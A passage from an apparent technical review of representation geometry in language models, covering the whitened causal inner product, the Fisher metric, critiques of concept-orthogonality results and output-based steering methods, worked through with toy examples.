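Whitening also fixes the steering error in the second model, where adding the gender probe's weights changed royalty. C⁻¹ converts the gender functional (1, 0) into (4, −4), a multiple of the displacement (1, −1) that changes only gender. Park and colleagues prove that every causal inner product likewise maps each concept's unembedding direction to the displacement that changes that concept without changing the concepts separable from it.

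### Which tokens count, and how much

The invariance proof doesn't depend on weighting every token equally. We can weight the vocabulary however we like when computing C, and the two toy models will still give the same angle as long as we use the same weights in both.

| Weights of man, woman, king, queen | Cosine between gender and royalty | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 90° |
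| 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | −0.6 | 127° |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.6 | 53° |

With the second set of weights, both concepts have variance 0.25 and their covariance is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. Inverting the covariance matrix makes the off-diagonal entry negative, and the cosine is −0.15/0.25 = −0.6. Steering is also no longer selective, because the displacement for gender is now proportional to (1, −0.6). Raising the log-odds of woman over man by 1 therefore lowers those of king over man by 0.6.

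Park and colleagues use uniform weights because separable concepts may be correlated in natural text for incidental reasons. If French texts were disproportionately about men, for example, weighting words by their frequency would introduce a correlation between language and gender. But sampling uniformly from the vocabulary makes the result depend on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose the toy vocabulary gains a second spelling, "Queen", with the same vector as "queen". The log-odds among the original four tokens don't change, but the uniform covariance does, and the angle between gender and royalty rises from 90 to about 100 degrees. Real vocabularies contain many such duplicates, as well as word fragments. Park and colleagues note that LLaMA-2 uses the token for the French word "bas" inside "basalt" and "basin", which adds noise to the estimated directions.

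The matrix C also has a meaning that doesn't depend on any theory of concepts. Adding a displacement v to the hidden state changes the logit of token y by v·u(y), and vᵀCv is the variance of these changes across the vocabulary. A displacement is therefore long under C if it changes the logits of different tokens by very different amounts. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) try both this length and Euclidean length when building steering vectors. They take the differences between hidden states for contrasting prompts, divide each difference by its length, and add up the results, so that a few long differences don't dominate the sum.

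Starting from prompts makes it possible to study concepts such as truthfulness, which no pair of tokens expresses. It also avoids the ambiguity of word pairs: "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their place in a deck of cards. However, the whitened length still gives a token that is almost impossible in the context the same weight as the most likely one. Weighting the tokens by the model's own probabilities in that context turns C into the matrix of the Fisher metric.

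### What the experiments measured

Park and colleagues estimated directions for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb endings, plurals, gender and pairs of languages. For each concept, they averaged the unembedding differences of 4 to 63 word pairs. They compared each pair with a direction estimated from the other pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the pairs aligned with that direction considerably better than 100,000 random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". This is good evidence for the first assumption, that a concept has one direction, at least for concepts that single tokens can express.

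They next computed the whitened inner product between each pair of concepts. Most values were close to zero, and the larger ones occurred mainly within groups of related concepts, such as the verb forms and the language pairs. They were surprised that the Euclidean inner product gave a similar picture in LLaMA-2. One explanation is that training favours coordinates in which a concept's functional and displacement point the same way, as Jiang and colleagues found in their simulations. Whitening still improved some values, such as those between word frequency and unrelated concepts. In Gemma 2B, a smaller model from Google, only the whitened inner product showed a meaningful pattern. Park and colleagues suggest that the origin of Gemma's unembedding space may be meaningful because the model uses the same vectors for input. This can't be the whole explanation, because the origin cancels when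 we subtract one unembedding vector from another.

Two further tests measure the same quantity, so they aren't separate evidence. One checks that the strengths of the gender and English-or-French concepts are uncorrelated across LLaMA-2's vocabulary. If the displacements for two concepts are C⁻¹a and C⁻¹b, the covariance of their strengths is aᵀC⁻¹CC⁻¹b = aᵀC⁻¹b, which is their whitened inner product. So the test can't fail if the two concepts are orthogonal under that inner product.

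The other is a steering experiment with 15 contexts in which the model expects "king". Adding the gender displacement raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" almost unchanged. The logits are linear in the final hidden state, so adding the displacement αC⁻¹a changes the log-odds of any word pair with unembedding difference b by αaᵀC⁻¹b in every context. Testing 15 contexts therefore gives no more evidence than testing one. Log-odds also don't show how probable either word is.

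The experiment's lists of most likely words are more informative, because they are drawn from the whole vocabulary. After "Long live the", the top five changed from forms of "king" and "queen" to "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women" at the highest steering strength. In another context, the fifth most likely word at that strength was the fragment "em", which begins words such as "emperor".

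### Right angles by chance

In high-dimensional spaces, most pairs of directions are nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.022 for Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions. We would therefore expect a cosine near zero between the gender and language directions even if they had nothing to do with meaning.

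Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues make this objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, published in the ICLR 2025 blogpost track. They challenge the original proposal, but most of their experiments concern a sequel, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024). Park and colleagues represent a category such as "animal" by a single vector in the whitened space. They prove that, under their definitions, the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". They tested this on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in hierarchies.

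Golechha and colleagues reply that whitening makes results like this almost automatic. Their argument starts with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens, in which whitening can make all the token vectors orthogonal and equally long. Take six tokens, a to f, and invent a category, "blegg", that contains a, b and c. Represent it by the average of the three vectors. If every token vector has length 1, the dot product of "blegg" with a is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. "Blegg" is therefore orthogonal to a minus "blegg", exactly as the theorem predicts for "animal" and "mammal", although the category is meaningless. (The post uses the sum instead of the average, which would give −2 instead of 0. The average has the length that the hierarchy paper prescribes, and the example then works.)

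This extreme case also shows how much whitening can erase. If we subtract the average first, as in the definition of C, whitening a model with d dimensions and d + 1 tokens always puts the tokens at the corners of a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle. For man, woman, king and queen in three dimensions, this is a regular tetrahedron. Its opposite edges are perpendicular, so the steps from man to woman and from king to queen would become perpendicular however close to parallel they were before.

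Real models have many more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all their token vectors orthogonal. LLaMA-2, for example, has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. Golechha and colleagues argue that most of the vectors will still be nearly orthogonal, for the same reason that random vectors are. Whitening strengthens this effect by giving every direction equal variance. If one direction holds half the variance of a large set of normally distributed vectors and the rest is spread evenly, the typical cosine between two of them is about 0.34 in size, however many dimensions there are. After whitening, it falls to 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. The contrast between Gemma's Euclidean and whitened results could therefore come partly from scaling down a few dominant directions, which doesn't require whitening to treat separable concepts specially.

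Golechha and colleagues reran the hierarchy paper's code on other inputs. They got plots similar to those for the animal categories when they used categories of emotion words, lists of unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and even an untrained, random unembedding matrix. They conclude that the orthogonality results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", and object that a transformation that makes joy and sadness look orthogonal is a poor tool for studying meaning.

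The post's objection about opposites is weaker than the rest. In this framework, a concept such as gender is a difference between vectors, so the vectors for two opposite words need not point in opposite directions. Subtracting a displacement from the final hidden state reverses every change in log-odds that adding it would cause, so such a geometry still allows steering both ways, contrary to the post's claim.

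### The reply and its controls

Kiho Park, the first author of both papers, replied in the comments on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. He agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described new ones. He also pointed out that the emotion plot used vectors for sadness and for all emotions together, but none for joy. When he estimated vectors for sadness and joy from the critics' word lists, their cosine was 0.2246, about ten times the typical size for random directions in Gemma. According to the critics, the authors also argued by email that joy and sadness are causally separable, because some contexts make both words more likely, so their vectors needn't be opposed. But if they are separable, their causal inner product should be zero, and 0.22 is not especially close to zero.

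In the first new baseline, Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a random one, so "mammal" might have a parent unrelated to animals. The cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference was then no longer near zero. They take this as evidence that high dimension alone doesn't explain the original result, but random vectors would behave the same way. The cosine moves away from zero because unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal. If a parent p and a child c are orthogonal and equally long, p·(c − p) is −p·p, and the cosine is about −0.71.

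The second baseline shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens but kept the structure of the lists. After shuffling, a child category might in effect contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent those three words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The orthogonality remained. This supports the critics, because including the child's words in the parent's list was enough to produce it. A commenter on the critique's longer version had suspected this, asking why anyone would expect the plots to look different when the words in a category also help define the axes.

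The third test is the most convincing. Park and colleagues split the words so that they estimated a parent category and its child from different words. The orthogonality remained with the real vectors but disappeared with shuffled ones. For it to remain, the vectors for mammal words must share a component with those for other animal words, which neither high dimension nor overlapping word lists would produce. So the whitened vectors contain information about semantic categories.

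This defense applies more to the hierarchy result than to the original claim about separable concepts. For gender and language, the claim predicts a cosine near zero, which would also be expected by chance, so the informative results are the larger cosines between related concepts. Shared words could produce some of these. For example, the list for one verb concept pairs "accept" with "accepts", and the list for another pairs "accept" with "accepted". If all token vectors were orthogonal and equally long, the difference vectors for these two pairs would have a cosine of 0.5 just because both pairs start from "accept".

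A suitable control would shuffle the unembedding vectors among the tokens, keep the 27 word lists and recompute all the inner products. If related concepts stood out more with the real vectors than with the shuffled ones, shared words couldn't be the whole explanation. Splitting the lists so that no two concepts share a word would test the same point. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar chance level for a different measurement. Random low-dimensional subspaces of a space with about 4,000 dimensions meet at 88.7 degrees on average, so an observed angle of 88 degrees would be unremarkable.

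### Does whitening help in practice?

Another reason to prefer an inner product would be that it gives better results on some other task, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on an unembedding matrix. Without whitening, the learned features were completely different and had no coherent meaning, judging by the words that activated them most. Squared reconstruction error depends on the inner product, so a few high-variance directions can dominate it unless whitening equalizes the variance. This practical reason to whiten would apply even if the theory of causal separability were wrong.

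*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared people's ratings of words on semantic scales with the projections of the words' vectors onto matching directions, and found that whitening lowered the agreement. Many pairs of directions had Euclidean cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. The paper interprets this overlap as real semantic structure, because people's ratings on different scales are also correlated. Whitening removes this shared variance. The result doesn't refute Park and colleagues, whose criterion is whether we can vary two concepts independently, not whether people associate them, but an inner product suited to one purpose may be worse for the other.

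If whitening reveals the natural geometry of concepts, then aligning two representation spaces to translate between languages should work better after whitening each space with its own unembedding covariance. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested this prediction across 17 models and four language pairs, and found that the directions whitening singles out gave no measurable benefit over random directions stretched by the same amounts. This comparison separates the choice of directions from the general effect of evening out variance. The paper also found that unembedding differences for particular concepts are concentrated in the directions where the vocabulary varies most, which are the directions that whitening shrinks most.

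Whitening may not matter much for hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) analysed Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors and reached similar conclusions with and without whitening. In its theoretical model, which uses only how often words occur together, the difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's vector is still nearly orthogonal to the parent's vector. The orthogonality can therefore be real and reflect meaning without showing that the network has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

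Other work adopts or modifies the inner product. Xiong builds the shared space for tokens and contexts on it. The alternative in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* applies to vectors that depend on the input instead of the fixed unembedding vectors, and its assumption that all atoms have equal length has the same role as setting D to the identity. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the inverse covariance to study how concepts interact across languages, and treats inner products near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable. This reverses the original argument, which assumed separability and derived orthogonality from it. Since unrelated directions are also nearly orthogonal in a space with this many dimensions, a value near zero can't show that a model can vary the two concepts independently.

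## Can the output distribution define distance between hidden states?

The whitened inner product doesn't depend on which tokens are plausible in a given context. We can instead call two hidden states close if they lead to nearly the same next-token probabilities. The KL divergence between two predictions depends only on these probabilities, so it has the same value in every distribution-equivalent model. But it doesn't define angles, and it isn't a distance because the divergence from h to h′ generally differs from the divergence from h′ to h. For a small change in h, however, it is approximately half the squared length of that change under an inner product called the Fisher metric.

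### From a divergence to an inner product

Let Z(h) = log Σ exp(h·u(y)) be the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so that log p(y|h) = h·u(y) − Z(h). In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues start from the following facts.

1. For two hidden states h and h′, the log ratio of a token's probabilities is (h − h′)·u(y) + Z(h′) − Z(h).
2. The KL divergence is the average of this ratio over tokens, weighted by p(y|h). Averaging replaces u(y) with the expected unembedding μ(h) = Σ p(y|h)u(y), so KL = Z(h′) − Z(h) − μ(h)·(h′ − h).
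3. The gradient of Z at h is μ(h). The divergence is therefore the gap between Z(h′) and the value we would predict for it by following the tangent to Z at h. Mathematicians call such a gap, for any convex function, a Bregman divergence.
4. As h changes, p(y|h) changes at the rate p(y|h)(u(y) − μ(h)). Differentiating μ(h) therefore gives the matrix F(h) = Σ p(y|h)(u(y) − μ(h))(u(y) − μ(h))ᵀ. This is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors when we draw tokens from the model's own prediction.
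5. For a small displacement v, the tangent accounts for the constant and linear parts of Z(h + v). What remains is KL ≈ ½vᵀF(h)v.

F(h) is the matrix of the Fisher metric at h. The squared length of a displacement v is vᵀF(h)v, which is the variance of the logit changes v·u(y) when y is drawn from the model's predicted distribution. A displacement that raises the logits of all likely tokens equally is therefore very short, even if it changes the logits of unlikely tokens by different amounts.

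In the toy model at h = (1, 2), μ(h) is (0.731, 0.881), the probabilities of a female and a royal word. The variances are 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197 and 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105. Gender and royalty are independent in the output, so F has these variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Displacement from (1, 2) | ½vᵀFv | Exact KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.00098 | 0.00097 |
| (1, 0) | 0.098 | 0.083 |
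| (−1, 0) | 0.098 | 0.111 |
| (0, 1) | 0.052 | 0.041 |
| (3, 0) | 0.885 | 0.512 |

The approximation is good for the shortest step and poor for the longest. It also gives the steps (1, 0) and (−1, 0) the same value, although the second changes the prediction more because it makes the predicted gender less certain.

We can measure the distance between states that are far apart by adding up short Fisher lengths along the shortest path between them. If the path can pass through any distribution over the vocabulary, the shortest length is 2 arccos Σ √(p(y)q(y)), where p and q are the two predictions. This is the Fisher–Rao distance, which, unlike the KL divergence, is the same in both directions. Between (1, 2) and (2, 2) it is 0.385, while the metric at the starting point alone would give √0.197 = 0.443. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (Jukić and Titov, 2026) uses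 this distance to limit how far a model's predictions drift during training.

However, the shortest path may include distributions that no hidden state can produce. In the toy model, these are distributions where gender and royalty are correlated. The formula then gives only a lower bound on the length of a path through hidden states, and finding the shortest of these paths usually requires a numerical search.

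*A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (Zhang, 2025) proves a bound in the other direction. The Fisher–Rao distance is at most s/√2 times the Euclidean distance between the hidden states, where s is the largest factor by which the unembedding matrix stretches a vector. Hidden states that are very close in Euclidean distance must therefore give similar predictions, but states that are far apart may also give similar predictions.

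### The same lengths in every rewriting

Suppose we rewrite the model so that h becomes Ah and u becomes A⁻ᵀu + s. The probabilities stay the same, and the constant s has no effect on a covariance. The new Fisher matrix is therefore F′ = A⁻ᵀFA⁻¹, which is how an inner product on displacements should transform. A displacement v becomes Av, and its squared length is

(Av)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀFA⁻¹)(Av) = vᵀFv.

The same calculation with two different displacements shows that angles don't change either.

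In the second toy model, F′ has rows (0.302, 0.105) and (0.105, 0.105). The displacement that changes only gender is (1, −1), and its squared length is 0.302 − 0.210 + 0.105 = 0.197, as before. The gender probe's weight vector, (1, 0), has a larger squared length, 0.302, because adding it to a hidden state in this model also changes royalty.

The Fisher metric is also insensitive to components that don't affect the output. In the three-dimensional toy model whose third entry stores the number of tokens, a nonzero displacement along the third axis has length zero, so F is strictly a degenerate metric.

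As Zhang points out, a general change of coordinates distorts the eigenvalues of F, which are its squared lengths along perpendicular unit directions. Only rotations and changes of overall scale preserve the eigenvalue ratios, so these aren't the coordinate-free summary Zhang suggests. In our example, the ratio is 1.9 in the first toy model and 5.8 in the second. Zhang's other suggestion, to first choose coordinates in which the hidden states have identity covariance, works better. Only rotations then remain, so the eigenvalues of F in those coordinates are the same for every rewriting.

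### Whitening as a special case

Zhang writes F(h) in matrix form as Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where the rows of W are the unembedding vectors and p is the list of next-token probabilities. In a model without an output bias, every logit is zero at h = 0, so all tokens are equally likely and F(0) is C, the unweighted covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors.

The whitened inner product uses C⁻¹ instead of C because it applies to functionals, while the Fisher metric applies to displacements. Any inner product N on displacements also defines the length of a functional w as the largest value w takes on any displacement of length 1, which equals √(wᵀN⁻¹w). The matching inner product on functionals, called the dual, has matrix N⁻¹. The whitened inner product is therefore the dual of the Fisher metric at h = 0.

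In a typical transformer, the final RMSNorm gives the normalized vector length √d, so no context produces a hidden state of zero unless the learned gains remove the vector entirely. Whitening therefore measures how displacements would change a prediction that a trained model rarely or never makes, one that assigns all tokens equal probability.

This matters because F(h) can vary considerably with h. If we remove "queen" from the toy vocabulary, the angle between the gender and royalty functionals is 60 degrees under the whitened inner product but 37 degrees under the dual of the Fisher metric at h = (1, 2). With all four tokens, the angle is 90 degrees in every context because gender and royalty are always independent, but lengths still change. The squared length of the displacement (1, 0) is 0.25 at h = 0, 0.197 at h = (1, 2) and 0.0066 when the first entry of h is 5.

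So a cosine computed with the Fisher metric describes two directions at a particular hidden state, not two concepts in general. A researcher who wants one inner product for the whole model could average F(h) over many contexts. The average transforms correctly because each term does, but it depends on the choice of contexts. Weighting tokens by their average predicted probability gives a covariance that differs from this average because it also includes the variation of μ(h) between contexts.

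### Two kinds of straight line

If the model satisfies the diversity condition, no two hidden states have the same expected unembedding μ(h). We can therefore use either h or μ(h) as coordinates for the output distributions, and draw a straight line between two distributions in either coordinate system. The two lines generally pass through different intermediate distributions.

Suppose a model has three tokens, "the", "Paris" and "Berlin", with unembedding vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The model assigns high probability to "Paris" in one context and to "Berlin" in another.

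| Prediction | the | Paris | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First context | 0.100 | 0.899 | 0.001 |
| Second context | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.899 |
| Midpoint in h | 0.625 | 0.187 | 0.187 |
| Midpoint in μ | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

Along the line in h, the log-odds change at a constant rate, so each token's probability at the midpoint is proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities at the ends. A token with almost no probability at one end is therefore unlikely at the midpoint, while "the", which is moderately likely at both ends, becomes the most likely token. Along the line in μ, the midpoint probabilities in this example are the arithmetic means of the probabilities at the ends.

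Park and colleagues explain the difference through the two directions of the KL divergence. For a candidate state h, the weighted sum of its divergences to the two endpoint states is (1 − t)KL(h‖h₀) + t KL(h‖h₁). By the Bregman formula, this sum exceeds its value at hₜ = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁ by KL(h‖hₜ), which is never negative, so hₜ, the point on the line in h, minimises the sum. These divergences are large when the candidate gives substantial probability to a token that is very unlikely under one endpoint, so the minimum favours tokens that are reasonably likely under both.

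If we instead add up the divergences from the endpoints to the candidate, with weights 1 − t and t, the sum is Z(h) − μₜ·h plus a constant, where μₜ = (1 − t)μ(h₀) + tμ(h₁). Its gradient is μ(h) − μₜ, so the minimum is where μ(h) = μₜ, which is a point on the straight line between the endpoints in μ. These divergences are large when the candidate gives very little probability to a token that is likely under an endpoint. Points on this line therefore favor tokens that are likely under either endpoint, like "or", while points on the first line favor tokens that are likely under both, like "and".

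The paper illustrates this with a language model. Near the middle of the line in h, tokens such as "the" and "called" became more likely, while "Paris" and "Berlin" became less likely. The paper also uses CLIP, a model that matches captions to images with the same softmax formula. At the midpoint in h between "a black dog" and "a white dog", a picture of a black-and-white dog was much more likely than at either end. These are chosen examples, not averages over many pairs, but the minimisation result holds for any pair.

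Park and colleagues also say that the line in μ gives a linear mixture of the two distributions. This is exact for the expected unembedding, but it isn't generally true of the token probabilities. In the original toy model, the hidden state (4, −4) gives "woman" a probability of 0.96, and (−4, 4) gives "king" the same probability. An even mixture would give both tokens 0.48 and the other two about 0.02 each. The midpoint in μ is (0.5, 0.5), which corresponds to h = 0 and gives all four tokens 0.25. This model, with four tokens in two dimensions, can't represent the mixture, in which gender and royalty are strongly correlated. The three-token model can represent mixtures of its distributions because it has only one more token than dimensions.

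The straight lines in h and in μ don't depend on the coordinates, because a rewriting turns h into Ah and μ into A⁻ᵀμ + s, and both maps keep straight lines straight. Neither line requires an inner product. Both generally differ from the shortest path under the Fisher metric, so "moving in a straight line" between two predictions could reasonably mean following any of these three paths.

Using both sets of labels also avoids the type mismatch between probes and displacements. Differences in μ are weighted sums of unembedding differences, so they are functionals, like a probe's weights. For a small displacement v, the change in μ is F(h)v. A researcher can therefore add probe weights to μ instead of h, which is the idea behind a method called dual steering.

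### When the model is confident

The expected unembedding is a weighted average of the unembedding vectors, so it always lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains them. In the toy model, this shape is a square with the four unembedding vectors at its corners. The hidden state has no such limit. As it moves further in one direction, the expected unembedding approaches the boundary of the square without reaching it.

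Near a corner, changing h has little effect on the prediction. At h = (5, 6), the probability of "queen" is 0.991, and the diagonal entries of F are 0.0066 and 0.0025. The Fisher metric therefore places states that confidently predict the same word close together, even when their log-odds differ considerably. Moving from (5, 6) to (8, 9) raises the log-odds of woman over man by 3, but both predictions are almost entirely "queen". For the same reason, two models can have a small KL divergence between their output distributions and very different hidden states.

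In exact arithmetic, F is never singular in a model that satisfies the diversity condition. The squared length vᵀFv is a variance, and every token has positive probability, so it is zero only if v changes all logits equally. The diversity condition rules this out for any nonzero v. But computers have limited precision and can't reliably invert a nearly singular matrix. Park and colleagues give the example of a context in which only "father" and "uncle" are plausible. The variance along the direction from "father" to "mother" is then close to zero, so using F⁻¹ to convert a gender probe into a displacement gives a very large step.

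The usual remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix and invert F + αI. Like the ridge penalty on a probe, this reintroduces a dependence on Euclidean length. With α = 0.005, the value Park and colleagues use, and the state (5, 6) in the first toy model, the gender functional converts to a multiple of (1, 0), which changes only gender. In the second toy model, the same procedure gives a multiple of (1, −0.33) instead of (1, −1). This displacement raises the log-odds of king over man by 0.67 for every unit it raises those of woman over man. Although the two models give identical probabilities, the regularized Fisher metric produces a different intervention in each.

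*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) makes α proportional to an eigenvalue statistic such as the median, and proves that this, unlike a fixed α, gives consistent results when we multiply all hidden states by the same number. The results are still inconsistent when we stretch some directions more than others. Adding αC instead of αI would avoid this problem at the final hidden state, because C transforms by the same rule as F. It would also mean relying on the whitened inner product wherever the prediction is so confident that F provides little information.

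### Earlier layers

Most interpretability research reads and changes vectors well before the final hidden state, where neither C nor F applies directly. The Fisher metric extends to these layers by pullback, which measures a displacement there by what it does later. Let v be a small displacement at some layer, and let J now be the Jacobian from that layer's vector to the final hidden state instead of to the logits. The final hidden state moves by about Jv, so the divergence is about

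½(Jv)ᵀF(Jv) = ½vᵀGv, with G = JᵀFJ.

For example, if the remaining layers only doubled the first entry, J would have 2 and 1 on its diagonal. At the toy state (1, 2), G would then have 0.786 and 0.105 on its diagonal, and a displacement of (0.5, 0) at the earlier layer would have the same length as (1, 0) at the final layer.

Rewriting the final hidden state with A turns J into AJ and F into A⁻ᵀFA⁻¹, so G doesn't change. If we rewrite the earlier layer with an invertible matrix B and adjust the later computation to match, G becomes B⁻ᵀGB⁻¹, and displacements keep their lengths. Even a smooth nonlinear change of coordinates would preserve the lengths of infinitesimal steps. But G also depends on the computation that follows the layer, so two separately trained models with identical output probabilities may have quite different metrics at layer 10, and no theorem matches their layers to each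 other.

Normalization also affects G. Just before the final RMSNorm, a displacement along the hidden state vector has length zero under G, because RMSNorm discards the vector's scale. At earlier layers, such a displacement usually affects the output. It rescales the vector in the residual stream but leaves each layer's normalized input, and therefore what the layer adds to the stream, the same. This changes the size of the vector relative to what the layer adds.

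G is expensive to write down. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, J has nearly 17 million entries, and computing it takes thousands of passes through the remaining layers. Fortunately, we rarely need the whole matrix. We can multiply G by any vector v in three steps:

1. Run the remaining layers from the original state and from a state moved slightly along v. The difference between the results, divided by the size of the move, approximates Jv.
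2. Compute the logit changes u(y)·Jv, subtract their average under the prediction, multiply each by its token's probability, and add up the unembedding vectors with these weights. The result is FJv.
3. Send this vector back through the layers with backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. This multiplies it by Jᵀ.

Repeatedly multiplying vectors by G is enough to find its largest eigenvalues and their directions, or to approximately solve equations such as Gv = w. G is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix of the prediction loss with respect to the layer's vector, so optimisation researchers had already developed tools for these computations. For two 8-billion-parameter models, Wang and colleagues keep only the thousand or so tokens that carry most of the probability and approximate G by 50 directions. At the final hidden state, Park and colleagues use the 20,000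 most likely of 262,000 tokens and report almost no loss of accuracy.

### How uneven the metric is in practice

Wang and colleagues measured the spread of G's eigenvalues using an effective rank, which equals n if n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero.

| Model and dimensions | Layer | Median effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 768 | 3 | 18 |
| | 6 | 29 |
| | 9 | 117 |
| | 11 | 131 |
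| Llama-3-8B, 4,096 | 8 | 4.3 |
| | 16 | 5.6 |
| | 24 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 4,096 | 6 | 3.2 |
| | 18 | 4.5 |
| | 27 | 6.1 |

They also found that, in GPT-2 Small, even the best multiple of the identity approximates G with a relative error of at least 97% at every layer. By comparison, the error would be 71% for a matrix with equal eigenvalues in half its directions and zeros in the rest. So Euclidean steps of equal length in different directions have very unequal effects on the next-token distribution.

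The figures for the larger models come from the 50-direction approximation, so they leave out the other 4,046 directions. All the figures also depend on Euclidean length. This is less of a problem in the residual streams of Llama and Qwen, because RMSNorm allows only rotations and a change of overall scale there, and neither changes the effective rank.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) tested the quadratic formula directly in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*. They perturbed vectors at intermediate layers and compared the change in output with the change predicted by G. The formula worked well for the KL divergence from the model's original prediction at moderate step sizes, where the change was large enough to measure. A linear formula worked much better for the loss on the actual next token. This is expected because G measures how much the prediction changes,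 regardless of whether it improves. Any change increases the divergence from the original prediction, but a small step can raise or lower the probability of the correct token.

At almost every layer, perturbations along G's leading directions also changed the output by orders of magnitude more than perturbations of the same length at right angles to those directions. The gap usually widened towards the end of the network. Wang and colleagues and Mudarisov and colleagues both found that effective rank mostly rises with depth, although they define it differently.

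Wang and colleagues' guarantee for the quadratic formula holds only within a small radius, which shrinks as G's smallest relevant eigenvalue decreases, but the formula may still be useful beyond it. In simulations with small artificial models, typical steps were 82 to 1,183 times longer than the guaranteed radius, yet the direction computed from G had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the exact best direction. The formula may work less well in real transformers.

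### Tokens after the next one

The divergence underlying F and G compares predictions for a single token. A comma is a likely next token after both "My sister lives in Rome. Yesterday" and the same text with "brother", so a displacement that changes the encoded sibling from sister to brother could have almost zero length at the last position. The same displacement may still affect whether the model writes "she" or "he" one token later.

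Zhang expresses this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A hidden state's information about the next K tokens equals its information about the next token plus its information about the other K − 1 tokens once the next one is known. Zhang calls the second part the information surplus. Methods that speed up text generation by drafting several tokens at once, such as EAGLE, depend on this surplus. The paper bounds the surplus but doesn't measure it in real models.

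In a standard transformer, the final hidden state at one position affects later text only through the token chosen there, so F accounts for everything the model does with that vector. The problem arises at earlier layers, because the model keeps their keys and values for use at later positions. At those layers, a direction with almost no length under G may carry the sister's gender forward.

A wider pullback could include these effects. Mudarisov and colleagues already calculate how the vectors at all earlier positions affect the prediction at a target position. They score each position by the trace of its block of the matrix, which is zero if no path through the network leads from that position to the target. The trace sums the squared lengths that the metric assigns to perpendicular Euclidean unit vectors, so the score can change when we stretch the coordinates, unlike the metric itself.

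To cover the next K tokens, we can use the divergence between the two distributions over K-token continuations. It equals the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over continuations that the original model would produce. Its second-order term is the corresponding sum of pullback metrics, one for each predicted token. This summed metric would give the change from sister to brother a substantial length, but computing it requires sampling continuations, and the result depends on K. The pronoun in the example counts only if K is at least 2, and a detail that matters only three paragraphs later requires a much larger K.

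## Does steering by output-based distance work better?

Adding a probe's weights to the hidden state gives the probe a chosen reading while moving the state the shortest Euclidean distance. If we instead measure distance by how much the output distribution changes, a different displacement is shortest, and it should disturb the model's other predictions less. Three methods from 2026 use this idea: dual steering, FishBack and Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization (MISVO).

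### Adding the probe to the expected unembedding

Dual steering, by Park and colleagues, adds the probe's weight vector β to the expected unembedding μ(h) instead of the hidden state h. Starting from the state h₀, it searches for a state h with μ(h) = μ(h₀) + tβ, where t sets the steering strength. Both β and differences in μ are functionals, so this addition does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

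A model with three tokens shows how the two kinds of steering differ. Let the unembedding vectors be (0, 0) for "friend", (0, 1) for "father" and (1, 1) for "mother", so the gender probe is (1, 0). We make a second version of the model using the matrix A with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). In both versions, we steer the context "He is my" until "mother" is six times as likely as "father".

| Intervention | father | mother | friend |
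|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Add the probe to h, first version | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Add the probe to h, second version | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Add the probe to μ, either version | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Euclidean steering lowers the probability of "friend" in the first version and raises it in the second. In both versions, dual steering moves probability from "father" to "mother" and leaves the probability of "friend" unchanged.

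Park and colleagues object to judging steering by log-odds, as the earlier test with "king" and "queen" did, because constant log-odds don't imply constant probabilities. In the first version of the example, Euclidean steering keeps the odds of "father" over "friend" at exactly 2 to 1, but the probability of "friend" falls from 0.30 to 0.07 because "mother" takes a larger share. Dual steering keeps the probability of "friend" at 0.30 but changes the odds to 1 to 3. No method could preserve both here, so a researcher has to decide whether leaving "friend" unchanged means preserving its probability or the odds.

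### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 3.1 of Park and colleagues has two parts. The first says that if some state with the probe reading β·h = c minimises the KL divergence from the original prediction to the new one, dual steering leads to it. The proof is short:

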